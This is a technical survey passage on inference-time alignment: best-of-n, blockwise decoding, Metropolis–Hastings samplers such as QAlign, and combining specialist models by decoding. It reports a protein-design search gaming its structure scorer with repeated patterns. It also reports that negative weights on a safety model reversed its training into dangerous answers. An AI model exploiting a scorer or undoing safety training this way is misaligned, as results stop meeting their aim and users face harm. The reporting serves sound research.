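Best-of-n often does as well as RL fine-tuning when researchers plot reward against KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, offer a theoretical explanation. They consider responses of m tokens and an RL objective that maximises reward within a KL limit of δ nats per token. The solution is a tilted distribution t, with β chosen so that the limit is just met. If n = exp(mδ), then

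KL(best-of-n‖t) / m → 0 as m → ∞

Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most log n = mδ nats from the base model, so it respects the same limit. Yang and colleagues then show that its reward per token approaches the optimum. Finally, for any model and any reward, a distribution that respects the limit and comes within ε of the optimal reward has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from t.

The rest of the proof relies on the strong assumptions that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate rewards for the tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes the first assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of previous ones. The reward is still a sum of local terms, which suits a penalty for repeated words better than a judgement of whether a whole answer is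 helpful.

The required n is also very large. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 candidates, and one of 200 tokens needs about 485 million. The theorem concerns divergence divided by length, so the total divergence between the two distributions can still grow as responses get longer, provided that it grows more slowly than the length. The theorem also compares best-of-n with the ideal solution of the RL problem, which an actual training run may not reach.

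For short outputs, how closely best-of-n matches the tilt depends on how the scores are distributed. Best-of-n multiplies the base probability of a response by roughly n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, while the tilt multiplies it by a constant times exp(r(y)/β). The two match exactly only if log F increases linearly with the reward, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove for a continuous range of outputs. In numerical trials with randomly generated models and rewards, Yang and colleagues found divergences of at most 0.01 nats with more than 1,000 possible outputs, for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the divergences were still below 0.5 nats.

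Even a divergence within that range can matter. In the drain example, best-of-4 and the tilted distribution with β = 0.41 both diverge from the base model by 0.53 nats, and the divergence between them is 0.23 nats.

| | A | B | C | D | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 18% | 64% | 19% | 0.05% | 1.11 | 76% |
| Tilted, β = 0.41 | 32% | 31% | 36% | 1% | 1.21 | 72% |

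The tilted distribution has the higher average score because its probabilities reflect C's large lead. Best-of-4 has the higher win rate because a win by any margin counts the same. Best-of-4 also returns the dangerous instructions half as often, but neither the average score nor the win rate shows this.

### Whole responses or blocks

Ordinary best-of-n can waste a good opening if the response goes wrong later. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) proposes choosing more often, by generating several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeping the best, and repeating from there. In its experiments, this method reached the same reward as choosing among whole responses, with up to ten times fewer candidates. It can also show the user the first chosen continuation before generating the rest, whereas best-of-n must finish every response before choosing one.

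A simple calculation shows why blockwise selection needs fewer tokens. Suppose a response has ten blocks, and each is good with probability 1/2, independently of the others. On average, only one complete response in 1,024 has ten good blocks. With four candidates for each block, every block has a 15/16 chance of being good, and all ten are good 52% of the time. Whole-response selection would need about 760 responses to match that, while blockwise selection generates only as many tokens as four responses. More generally, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that when the reward is an average over independent parts, the number of whole responses needed for a given gain rises exponentially with length, but the number of candidates needed per part does not.

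*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar advantage with several objectives. On 1,024 prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 whole responses of up to 256 tokens. However, the comparison does not control for distance from the base model. Beirami and colleagues bound the KL divergence of blockwise selection by the expected number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n). For 16 blocks and four candidates, this bound is 10.2 nats, against 1.8 for whole-response best-of-16. The true values may be lower, but the bounds allow blockwise selection to move much further from the base model.

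It also needs a scorer that can judge an unfinished response by predicting how it will turn out. A program that checks final answers cannot do this, and a safety scorer may penalise instructions because their warning only comes in the next block. A full-length response in this experiment takes 64 scorer calls per objective instead of 16, though the scorer can be much smaller than the language model.

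Blockwise selection has another drawback when there are several objectives. The weights on the objectives determine which block is kept, and every later block depends on that choice, so a user who changes the weights must generate a new response. Whole-response selection is better for exploring trade-offs because the user can re-rank a saved pool of responses instead. Blockwise selection suits long answers with settled weights, provided that a reliable scorer for partial responses exists.

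## Metropolis–Hastings: revise one response repeatedly

Best-of-n writes every candidate from scratch. Metropolis–Hastings (MH), which physicists and statisticians developed between 1953 and 1970, keeps one current response and repeatedly proposes a replacement, often one that reuses part of the current text. It then accepts or rejects the replacement partly at random, with a probability that depends on the scores. Over many rounds, the distribution of current responses approaches the tilted distribution for any β the developer chooses.

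### The accept-or-reject step

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate a response with the frozen model and make it the current response.
2. Propose a new response, either from scratch or by changing the current one.
3. Compute an acceptance probability. With that probability, the new response becomes the current one. Otherwise the old one stays.
4. Record the current response, and go back to step 2.

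Let t be the target distribution, y the current response and y′ the proposed one, and let q(y′ | y) be the probability of proposing y′ when y is current. The acceptance probability is

a = min{1, [t(y′) · q(y | y′)] / [t(y) · q(y′ | y)]}

The t terms favour responses that are more likely under the target. The q terms correct for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other.

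The normalising constant Z in t(y) is unknown, but the rule needs only a ratio, and Z is the same for both responses:

t(y′)/t(y) = [p(y′)/p(y)] · exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β)

The simplest proposal ignores the current response and generates a new one from the base model, so q(y′ | y) = p(y′). The base probabilities then cancel too, which leaves

a = min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β)}

Take the blocked-drain question with weights of 0.6/0.4 and β = 1. Suppose the current response is C, the acid instructions, with a combined score of 1.8, and the model proposes A, the advice to call a plumber, with a score of 0.8. The chain of responses moves from C to A with probability exp(−1), or about 0.37. It would always accept the opposite move, which raises the score, but the model proposes A ten times as often as C. In the tilted distribution, where C has a probability of 0.127 and A has 0.467, the two effects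 balance exactly:

C to A: 0.127 × 0.50 × 0.37 = 0.023

A to C: 0.467 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.023

Every other pair of responses balances in the same way, a property called detailed balance. Therefore, once the current response follows the tilted distribution, every later response does too. As Faria, Agrawal and colleagues explain in *Quest* (2024), the chain also converges to this distribution from any starting response if it can reach any response from any other and does not cycle in a fixed pattern.

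In the example, convergence is fast. Each row below gives the chance that the current response is A, B, C or D.

| Responses generated | A: call a plumber | B: drain cleaner, short warning | C: strong acid, no warnings | D: whatever is under the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 49.8% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 47.7% | 34.9% | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| 8 | 46.9% | 34.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
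| Tilted distribution | 46.7% | 34.3% | 12.7% | 6.3% |

With four responses, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from MH's output distribution is 0.0014 nats, compared with 0.007 for soft best-of-4. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) prove in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that, for every number of responses, MH with whole-response proposals is at least as close to the target as soft best-of-n, as measured by KL divergence in both directions and by many other measures. The improvement adds almost no overhead, since a developer can generate and score all the proposals in parallel and run the accept-or-reject steps afterwards.

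The difference may also be too small to notice. In their tests, which apply MH to combinations of trained models, the two methods differed by at most 0.14 percentage points in accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Neither method can return a response that the model never proposed, and four independent proposals miss C 81% of the time. Kurennoy and colleagues describe a family of targets for which the number of proposals needed grows exponentially with response length. One way to try to improve on this is to use proposals that keep part of the current response.

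### Rewriting from a random cut

Earlier MH methods for text often changed one word at a time. Faria and colleagues argue that such chains easily get stuck, because changing one good sentence into another this way means passing through many bad ones. Their method, QUEST, picks a token position in the current response uniformly at random, keeps everything before it and has the frozen model write a new ending. If it picks the first position, the model rewrites the whole response, so any response can follow any other.

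To derive the acceptance rule for the tilted distribution, write the current response as an opening h and an ending s, and the proposal as the same opening with a new ending s′. Let the whole responses have N_old and N_new tokens. The opening's probability cancels in the target ratio:

t(y′)/t(y) = [p(s′ | h) / p(s | h)] · exp((r_new − r_old)/β)

The chance of proposing the new response through this cut is p(s′ | h)/N_old, and the chance of proposing the old one from the new one is p(s | h)/N_new. The proposal ratio is therefore

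[p(s | h)/N_new] / [p(s′ | h)/N_old] = [p(s | h) / p(s′ | h)] · [N_old/N_new]

Multiplying the two ratios cancels the probabilities of both endings:

a = min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × N_old/N_new}

Sometimes several cuts could produce the same new response. The flows balance for each cut separately, so they also balance in total.

The rule requires two scores and two lengths but no token probabilities, so Faria and Smith expect their version, QAlign, to work through a text-only API. The original QUEST needed token probabilities because its target was proportional to exp(r/β) alone, without the base model's p, so the probabilities of the endings did not cancel. Including p simplified the rule and gave QAlign the same target as RL with a KL penalty.

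The length ratio removes a bias toward long responses, though it can look like a preference for short ones because, at equal scores, the chain accepts a proposal that doubles the length only half the time. The bias arises because a longer response has more positions to cut at, so the chain is less likely to choose any particular cut and leave the response through it. Without the ratio, a 400-token response would appear twice as often, relative to a 200-token one, as the target requires. Dropping the ratio would therefore work against the brevity reward.

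The simple rule also assumes that the model writes every ending with the same prompt and sampling settings. It may be tempting to ask the model to revise its answer instead, for example to make it safer. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* shows the complication. This 2026 paper has a language model revise training tasks rather than responses, and accepts each revision on the basis of the reward difference. Exact MH would also need the factor

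[p(y′) · K(y | y′)] / [p(y) · K(y′ | y)]

where K is the probability that the prompted model turns one text into the other. With an instruction to improve safety, a model might often turn the acid instructions into the drain-cleaner answer and almost never do the reverse. The exact rule would compensate by rejecting most of these revisions. If a developer leaves out the factor, the revision prompt influences the result in a way that β does not control. The procedure may still find good responses, but it no longer samples from a known target.

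Choosing where to cut the response can also improve proposals. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) compared three kinds of proposals for generating XML documents that must follow a grammar, and measured the share of branches in a program's code that the documents exercised. Ordinary grammar-constrained generation reached 10.7%. Ten MH steps raised this to 12.0% with complete rewrites, 12.2% with random cuts and 12.8% with a rule that gives some cut positions priority. The priority rule reached 12.1% after only two steps, nearly as much as random cuts achieved in ten. With such a rule, the length ratio is replaced by the ratio of the probability of choosing that cut in the new response to the probability of choosing it in the old one.

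### QAlign against best-of-n, voting and DPO

Faria and Smith ran two sets of experiments in which QAlign generated a chain of responses to each question and then chose an answer by majority vote. For example, if 600 of 1,000 solutions to a mathematics problem give 42 as the answer, QAlign chooses 42, even if those solutions reason differently. Voting alone usually improves accuracy on such problems, because correct solutions agree with one another more often than wrong ones do.

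The first set of experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model that Faria and Smith trained for mathematics, on pairs of solutions selected using known answers. Each method could use up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the budget grew, while majority voting over ordinary samples soon stopped improving. Best-of-n did better than QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise.

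On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, so best-of-n and reward-weighted voting were less accurate. QAlign eventually matched plain majority voting, which does not use the reward model. This is evidence that QAlign is robust to a poor reward model, but it also means the reward model added nothing to the final accuracy there.

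The second set is closer to general alignment. Its base model was Tülu3-8B-SFT, which had been trained on example answers, and its scorer was the general-purpose Tülu 3 reward model. For comparison, Faria and Smith used a version of the same base model trained with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs. Every method had 1,024 responses per question, and the DPO model's final answer was also chosen by a vote over its responses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

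| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

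MATH500 contains harder mathematics problems, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a response follows detailed instructions. IFEval responses have no short final answer to vote on, so the voting methods chose the response whose words overlapped most with the others.

On all five tests, QAlign beat every other method that used the same frozen model. Its lead over the DPO model is much less secure. QAlign was ahead on MATH500 and TruthfulQA but slightly behind on the other three, and without TruthfulQA the averages are 70.9% and 70.7%, effectively a tie. Even a tie is impressive for a method that changes no weights, although it takes about a thousand revisions per question.

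The gains in the paper's list of contributions are larger: 35% on GSM8K and 98% on GSM-Symbolic in the first set, and 57% on average in the second. These are relative to a single generation, so they include the benefit of voting. In the second set, a 57% relative gain implies that a single response averaged about 43%. Majority voting over ordinary samples adds about 20 percentage points, reaching 62.3%, and sampling from the tilted distribution with QAlign adds about five more, reaching 67.1%.

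Those five points combine the effect of having a reward with the effect of using MH. The reward-weighted vote helps to separate them. It also targets the tilted distribution, but it generates responses independently and gives each one a vote of weight exp(r/β). On the four tests with short answers, majority voting averages 59.7%, the weighted vote 61.6% and QAlign 65.0%, which suggests that MH made better use of the same reward model. Faria and Smith do not report the accuracy of a single response from the chain, so the experiments give little evidence about using MH to write an email or give advice, where the answer can't be chosen by counting votes.

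Best-of-n did poorly in the table, but its accuracy peaked at a smaller budget, so a developer who had tuned n would have gotten a better result.

A chain of T responses requires roughly half as many new tokens as T independent responses. A random cut falls halfway through a response on average, so if each response has N tokens, the chain requires about (T + 1)N/2 new tokens. But each revision has to wait for the previous one. If a full response takes ten seconds, 1,024 independent responses can be ready in ten seconds with enough hardware, while a single chain takes about 85 minutes. Sixteen parallel chains of 64 responses would take between five and six minutes, but each would have to move away from its own starting point.

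### β, the starting point and the number of steps

Faria and Smith chose β by trying values on 128 GSM8K training examples until the chain accepted about half of its proposals. This gave β = 1 for the mathematics reward model and 0.5 for the general one. A 50% acceptance rate keeps the chain moving between responses, but it does not determine how heavily to weight the reward against the base model's probabilities. If that trade-off matters, it makes more sense to choose β based on the outcomes people want and then check whether the chain still moves.

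A small β can almost stop the chain from moving. In the drain example, the chain accepts 82% of whole-response proposals at β = 1. At β = 0.1, C makes up 99.8% of the target, and the model takes 20 steps on average to first propose it. After that, the chain leaves C about once in 8,000 steps. If the scorer has overrated a response, a long run at small β will mostly return copies of it.

The acceptance rate depends on how widely the rewards vary relative to β, so changing the reward weights can change it. Suppose two standardised rewards each have a weight of 0.5. The standard deviation of their weighted sum is 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.32 if their correlation is −0.8. The same β then steers the responses much less, and acceptance rises. A developer who compares several weightings should record the acceptance rate for each.

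A high acceptance rate can also be misleading if most revisions change little. Suppose the tenth token of a 200-token response commits it to recommending acid. Only 5% of random cuts fall early enough to change that token, so the chain takes 20 steps on average to resample it, and may accept many new versions of the closing sentence in the meantime. Neighbouring responses in a chain therefore resemble one another, and 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent draws from the same distribution.

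The first responses still reflect the starting point, so developers usually discard an initial stretch, called the burn-in. One sign that the burn-in is over is a levelled-off average score. *Mind the gap*, a study of protein design, shows this pattern in Monte Carlo runs, where the score settles at a level that depends on the temperature, the counterpart of β. But the score can also level off when a chain is stuck, so comparing several chains with different starting responses is a better check. If one chain recommends only plumbers and another only drain cleaners, neither has run long enough.

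*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) notes that convergence can take exponentially many steps when responses are long or the proposals or starting points are poor. To avoid this, it runs MH on a short opening, extends the result by a block of tokens and runs MH again, so that every stage starts from a reasonable text. It adapts this procedure from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), which applies MH to the base model's own likelihood rather than to a reward.

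He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, test two alternatives to a single chain. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses in parallel, duplicating promising ones and dropping weak ones. Replica exchange runs chains at several temperatures and swaps responses between them, so a low-temperature chain that is stuck can continue from a response found at a higher temperature, where chains explore more widely. Both methods improved more with extra computation than best-of-n and standard MH-type methods did. However, the experiments used no external reward, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain with several reward models.

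### Which response to return

MH produces a sequence of responses, but a user usually wants only one. Returning the last response gives an approximate draw from the tilted distribution. Returning the highest-scoring response in the chain is closer to best-of-n and brings back the risk of over-optimisation that sampling was supposed to reduce.

At β = 1 and weights of 0.6/0.4, the tilted distribution gives A the largest share, 47%, followed by B at 34% and C at 13%. A vote over a long enough chain therefore always returns A. This helps with mathematics problems, where the most common answer is often correct. For advice, voting removes the variety in the tilted distribution and leaves a single answer. QAlign's convergence guarantee applies to the chain but not to a vote over it, because the vote's result follows a different distribution.

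Any method that uses the whole chain must count repeats. When the chain rejects a proposal, the current response is counted again, which the lecture notes *Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms and Extensions* call a "wait state". These repeats give high-scoring responses their larger share. In the drain example, recording only accepted proposals would reduce C's share from 12.7% to 6.1%, close to its 5% under the base model. The pseudocode in *Quest* stores a response only when the chain accepts it, so implementing it literally would introduce this error.

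### Two searches for better proteins

Protein language models generate proteins, which are chains of amino acids, much as other language models generate text. *Steering Sequence Generation in Protein Language Models*, by Calvanese, Lombardi and colleagues, introduces Iterative Lookback Monte Carlo, which alternates between extending a sequence and revising the part already written. The revisions use MH, including its acceptance rule. The target distribution balances how plausible the sequence is under the model against a score for the desired property.

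Their method generated proteins with predicted melting temperatures up to 12 °C higher than those from alternatives using the same amount of computation. At equal plausibility, its sequences were also more diverse than those from standard generation. Diversity matters because laboratories usually test a batch of candidates, and very similar ones may all fail for the same reason.

*RosettaSearch* (Kshirsagar, Nie et al., 2026) also revises sequences repeatedly, but without an MH acceptance rule. It searches for a sequence that folds into a given shape. A general-purpose language model, o4-mini, receives a candidate, its scores and a description of the regions that fold badly, and proposes edits. A buffer stores every candidate, and each round continues from the highest-scoring ones. The method returns the best candidate found rather than a sample from a chosen distribution.

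The reward is a weighted sum of three measurements from the structure predictor RosettaFold3: its confidence (weight 1/11) and two measures of agreement with the desired shape (5/11 each). Kshirsagar and colleagues tested the method on about 400 design tasks, starting from sequences generated by LigandMPNN, a specialised design model. Each task allowed at most 75 structure predictions, 25 for each of three limits on the size of an edit. A design counted as a success if it passed thresholds for both confidence and overall similarity to the desired shape.

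The success rate rose from 7.9% to 20.5%. Random mutations with the same starting sequences, number of predictions and information about weak regions left it at 7.9%, so the language model's proposals must have caused the improvement. The success rate also depended on which language model was used, with Gemini-3 reaching 19.4% and the weaker o3-mini reaching 12.3%.

The results were less favourable under Chai-1, a second structure predictor that had not guided the search. The success rate rose from 3.1% to 5.3%, or to 6.7% for a version with two objectives. Chai-1 tends to give conservative predictions, which explains some of the difference between the two predictors' success rates. But the search also exploited the scorer by repeating short patterns that RosettaFold3 rated highly or adding long runs of a harmless amino acid. Kshirsagar and colleagues responded by giving the language model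 written warnings about repetition and length. The exploitation shows that leaving a model frozen does not prevent over-optimisation, and that checking results with a scorer that played no part in the search is worth the extra computation.

### Several rewards, and the comparison with RL

MH works with any scalarisation, because the acceptance rule uses only one number per response. It can also enforce a hard limit, such as a safety score of at least 1. If the chain starts from a response that meets the limit and rejects every proposal that doesn't, it never returns the acid instructions, and it converges to the tilted distribution over the responses that meet the limit.

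When each proposal is a whole new response, the developer can reuse a saved pool after a user changes the weights, as in best-of-n, and only has to repeat the accept-or-reject steps. If proposals instead regenerate the response from a random cut, the chain has already kept or discarded openings based on the old weights, so new weights strictly require a new chain.

Reweighting the old chain is an approximation that takes less compute. The developer multiplies the count of each response by exp(change in its combined score / β). When the weights change from 0.6/0.4 to 0.3/0.7 at β = 1, each copy of A counts 1.82 times, each copy of C counts 0.41 times, and B and D keep their counts. On a long chain, this gives A 65% and C 4%, matching the new target. Reweighting fails if the responses that the new weights favour rarely appeared in the old chain.

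These properties make MH a plausible alternative to RL for several objectives, but no published study appears to have run MH on a frozen language model with several rewards and compared the result with RL on the same rewards. QAlign's comparison with DPO uses a single general reward model, and DPO is not RL. RosettaSearch combines three objectives but has no acceptance rule or RL baseline. Kurennoy and colleagues come closest. They vary the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, but they use MH to correct the combined output of two models already specialised with DPO, and they do not train a model on the weighted sum.

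A fair comparison would give both methods the same base model, scorers, weights and β, and judge the responses with scorers that neither method used. It would have to report results for single responses as well as votes, since most requests that involve a trade-off between helpfulness, safety and brevity have no final answer to vote on.

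## Combining models trained on single objectives

A developer can train one model or one predictor per objective and choose how to weight the objectives during generation. This is a middle route between running a new search for every request and running RL for one weighting of the objectives. The amount of training depends on the number of objectives, which is small, not on the number of possible weightings.

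### The product of specialists

Suppose RL has trained a specialist for each objective to its exact optimum, starting from the same base model p and using the same β. Specialist i then follows its own tilted distribution:

πᵢ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". Now raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The weights add up to one, so the powers of p combine into p itself:

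π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ ∝ p(y)^(w₁+w₂) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y))/β) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The right-hand side is the tilted distribution for the weighted reward, so ideal RL on that reward would produce the same distribution as the product of the specialists. Combining the specialists this way requires no further training and no scorer at run time.

For the blocked-drain question at β = 1, the numbers are as follows.

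| Response | Helpfulness specialist | Safety specialist | Product, 0.6/0.4 | Average, 0.6/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: call a plumber | 20.2% | 78.4% | 46.7% | 43.5% |
| B: drain cleaner, short warning | 33.0% | 17.3% | 34.3% | 26.7% |
| C: strong acid, no warnings | 40.7% | 1.1% | 12.7% | 24.8% |
| D: whatever is under the sink | 6.1% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

The product column matches the tilted distribution from earlier. The last column averages the two specialists' probabilities, which is equivalent to picking one specialist at random for each request. Averaging produces the acid instructions twice as often as the product does, because a very low probability from one specialist lowers the product however high the other's probability is.

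The condition on β is easy to break without noticing. If the helpfulness specialist used β = 0.5 and the safety specialist used β = 1, nominal weights of 0.6/0.4 give an exponent of 1.2·r₁ + 0.4·r₂. Weights of 0.75/0.25 with a shared β of 0.625 give the same exponent, so the weights shown on the slider no longer match the effective ones.

### Multi-Objective Decoding

The product is defined over whole responses, and normalising it requires an infeasible sum over every possible response. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, proposed a shortcut called Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). At each step, MOD raises each specialist's next-token probabilities to the power of that specialist's weight, multiplies the results across specialists, and appends the token with the highest product. This is equivalent to choosing the token with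 the highest weighted sum of the specialists' logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed.

MOD's specialists must share a tokenizer but can differ in size. Rewarded soups can only average models with the same architecture and starting point, but the result is a single network, whereas MOD has to run every specialist at every token.

Shi and colleagues used PPO to train separate Llama-2-7B models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD scored higher than rewarded soups on every pair of objectives, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher with equal weights on all three. It scored lower on harmlessness and humour than models trained with a separate RL run for each weighting. On summarisation, it generally did better than both rewarded soups and the separate runs. All these scores came from reward models.

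They also combined three existing models that had never shared a training objective.

| Model or weights | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| General model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.75/0.10/0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.6 |

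The combination in the last row scored higher than the coding model on every measure, including coding. But equal weights produced worse code than any of the three models alone. The product identity does not apply to this experiment because the models have different starting points. There is therefore no guarantee that combining them will give a sensible compromise, and a developer has to test each weighting.

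Weights can be negative as long as they add up to one. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave dangerous answers. Shi and colleagues point out that this didn't require training an unsafe model. A safety-trained model contains enough information to reverse its own training, which is a reason to be cautious about giving outsiders full token probabilities.

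### Why the token-by-token rule is biased

Choosing the best token at each step can miss the best response, a limitation Shi and colleagues list. Sampling from the combined token probabilities instead of taking the top token does not fix this. Kurennoy and colleagues show why with an example that has two specialist models, equal weights and two-token responses.

Both specialists give 0 a probability of 3/8 as the first token and 1 a probability of 5/8. After a 0, both give each of the two possible second tokens a probability of 1/2. After a 1, one specialist gives the second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

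The token-by-token rule finds complete agreement on the first token, so it picks 1 with probability 5/8. The product over whole responses also depends on what comes next. After a 0, the second-token products add up to √(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. After a 1, they add up to √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. The two branches therefore have total products of

3/8 × 1 = 0.375 and 5/8 × 0.6 = 0.375

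and the target gives each of them 1/2. The token-by-token rule normalises the second step back to one and loses the factor of 0.6. In general, it is too fond of openings that lead to disagreement between the specialists later on. For helpfulness and safety, this could mean an opening that both accept, followed by details that only one of them would write.

The same bias affects other methods that add logits. Kurennoy and colleagues say it applies to MAHALO, which adds the weighted logits of several output layers, one per objective. Shen and colleagues introduced MAHALO in 2026 to combine rewards that a program can verify with rewards that it cannot. In its full form, MAHALO also discards unlikely tokens and selects using a reward for intermediate steps, which changes the distribution again.

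### Correcting the bias

The lost factors are available during generation. At each step, the sum of the products before normalisation is a number z between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if the specialists agree exactly. Let ρ be the product of all the z values along a response. Then

target probability ∝ token-by-token probability × ρ

so ρ is the weight each response needs. Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction that uses it. This is MH with whole-response proposals, except that the token-by-token rule generates the M responses and the acceptance probability is min{1, ρ_new/ρ_old}. The correction returns the response that is current at the end.

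In the example, ρ is 1 after a first token of 0 and 0.6 after a first token of 1. The chain starts in the disagreement branch with probability 5/8. One step moves 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/64 of the probability out of that branch and 3/8 × 5/8 × 0.6 = 9/64 into it, so the branch's probability falls to 34/64, or 17/32.

The natural alternative is importance resampling, which picks one of the M responses with probability proportional to ρ. Soft best-of-n is the same procedure with exp(r/β) as the weight. The table gives the probability of the disagreement branch, which should be 0.5.

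| Responses | MH | Importance resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.502 | 0.534 |

Kurennoy and colleagues prove that MH is at least as close to the target as soft best-of-n, and their theorem also covers importance resampling with these weights. It holds for every M and every convex f-divergence, a large family of distance measures that includes KL divergence. For KL divergence, MH is strictly closer whenever M is at least 2 and the token-by-token rule is biased.

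The proof compares the two methods by giving each candidate a random number U between 0 and 1. MH has the same output distribution as a rule that picks the candidate with the smallest U/ρ, and importance resampling has the same output distribution as a rule that picks the one with the smallest −log(1 − U)/ρ. When the two rules use the same random numbers but pick different candidates, the MH pick always has the larger ρ. With a limited number of candidates, MH still returns responses with large ρ too rarely, and importance resampling is further off because it favors even smaller ρ values.

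Simply returning the response with the largest ρ can be worse than applying no correction. With nine candidates, it gave results further from the target on some of Kurennoy and colleagues' test problems.

The advantage of MH grows as the specialists become more alike. If δ measures how far apart they are, the KL divergence from the target shrinks like δ⁴ without correction and like δ⁴ᴹ with MH using M responses. Importance resampling only divides the leading δ⁴ term by M². When the specialists are already close, halving δ therefore cuts the divergence about 256-fold for MH with two responses, but only 16-fold for importance resampling.

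Two implementation details can undo the correction. The values of z must come from each specialist's normalised probabilities, because the normaliser of the summed logits is a different number. If a developer bans unlikely tokens only after combining the specialists, some responses in the target become unreachable. A ban has to apply to every specialist before multiplication, and it changes the target.

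### Long responses defeat selection

To measure how much it matters when the pool lacks the right responses, Kurennoy and colleagues string together N independent copies of the two-token example. Each copy adds 0.032 nats to the KL divergence of the target from the token-by-token distribution. Getting reasonably close to the target requires a pool size M of roughly the exponential of the total divergence. In this family of examples, that means about 25 responses for 200 tokens, 600 for 400 tokens and 10 million for 1,000 tokens.

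The barrier applies to any rule that picks from finished responses, even one that uses the exact target. The saved ρ values give a lower bound on the improvement so far, which is the logarithm of the average ρ in a pool minus the average of log ρ, averaged over many pools. They cannot be used to determine how much error is left, because the missing responses may hold most of the target's probability.

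A small change to the generator removes the barrier in this example. If the rule multiplied the probability of each first token by the total that follows it, 1 or 0.6, it would choose 0 and 1 equally often and sample exactly from the target, with computation that grows only linearly with length. Computing these totals is infeasible for real models, but a network can learn to estimate them. Kurennoy and colleagues show that their comparison with importance resampling still holds when such estimates guide the generator, though poor estimates can make the uncorrected output worse.

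### What the correction changed in practice

Experiments on problems small enough to list every response combined three artificial models with a four-token vocabulary. The first MH step removed between 70% and 95% of the average KL divergence. With six-token responses, the divergence fell from 0.154 to 0.022 nats after one step and to 0.0003 after five. When the models were more sharply peaked, it started at 0.603 and was still 0.009 after eight steps. At a budget of nine full responses, MH had a lower estimated error than importance resampling on all 23 test problems. On 17 of them, it had the lowest estimated error of all the methods tried, including sequential Monte Carlo and replica exchange.

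For GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, two specialists were trained with DPO from the small model Gemma-4-E2B-it, one for accuracy and one for brevity. Each was an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared model. The table gives accuracy and average response length on all 1,319 test problems.

| Weight on accuracy | Token by token | MH, 3 responses | MH, 17 responses | Majority vote, 17 responses |
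|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.5%, 260 tokens | 89.3%, 248 tokens | 89.7%, 244 tokens | 91.2%, 256 tokens |
| 0.50 | 88.9%, 292 tokens | 90.1%, 272 tokens | 90.2%, 264 tokens | 91.3%, 287 tokens |
| 0.75 | 89.2%, 330 tokens | 90.2%, 304 tokens | 90.3%, 288 tokens | 91.5%, 324 tokens |

MH improved both objectives at every weighting, and three responses gave most of the gain in accuracy. Voting was even more accurate, but it saved few tokens and only works when answers can be counted. At equal weights, the 17-response correction reduced the KL divergence from the target by at least 1.64 nats on average, so the token-by-token output must have been at least that far from the target. For comparison, best-of-16 moves at most 1.84 nats from its base model.

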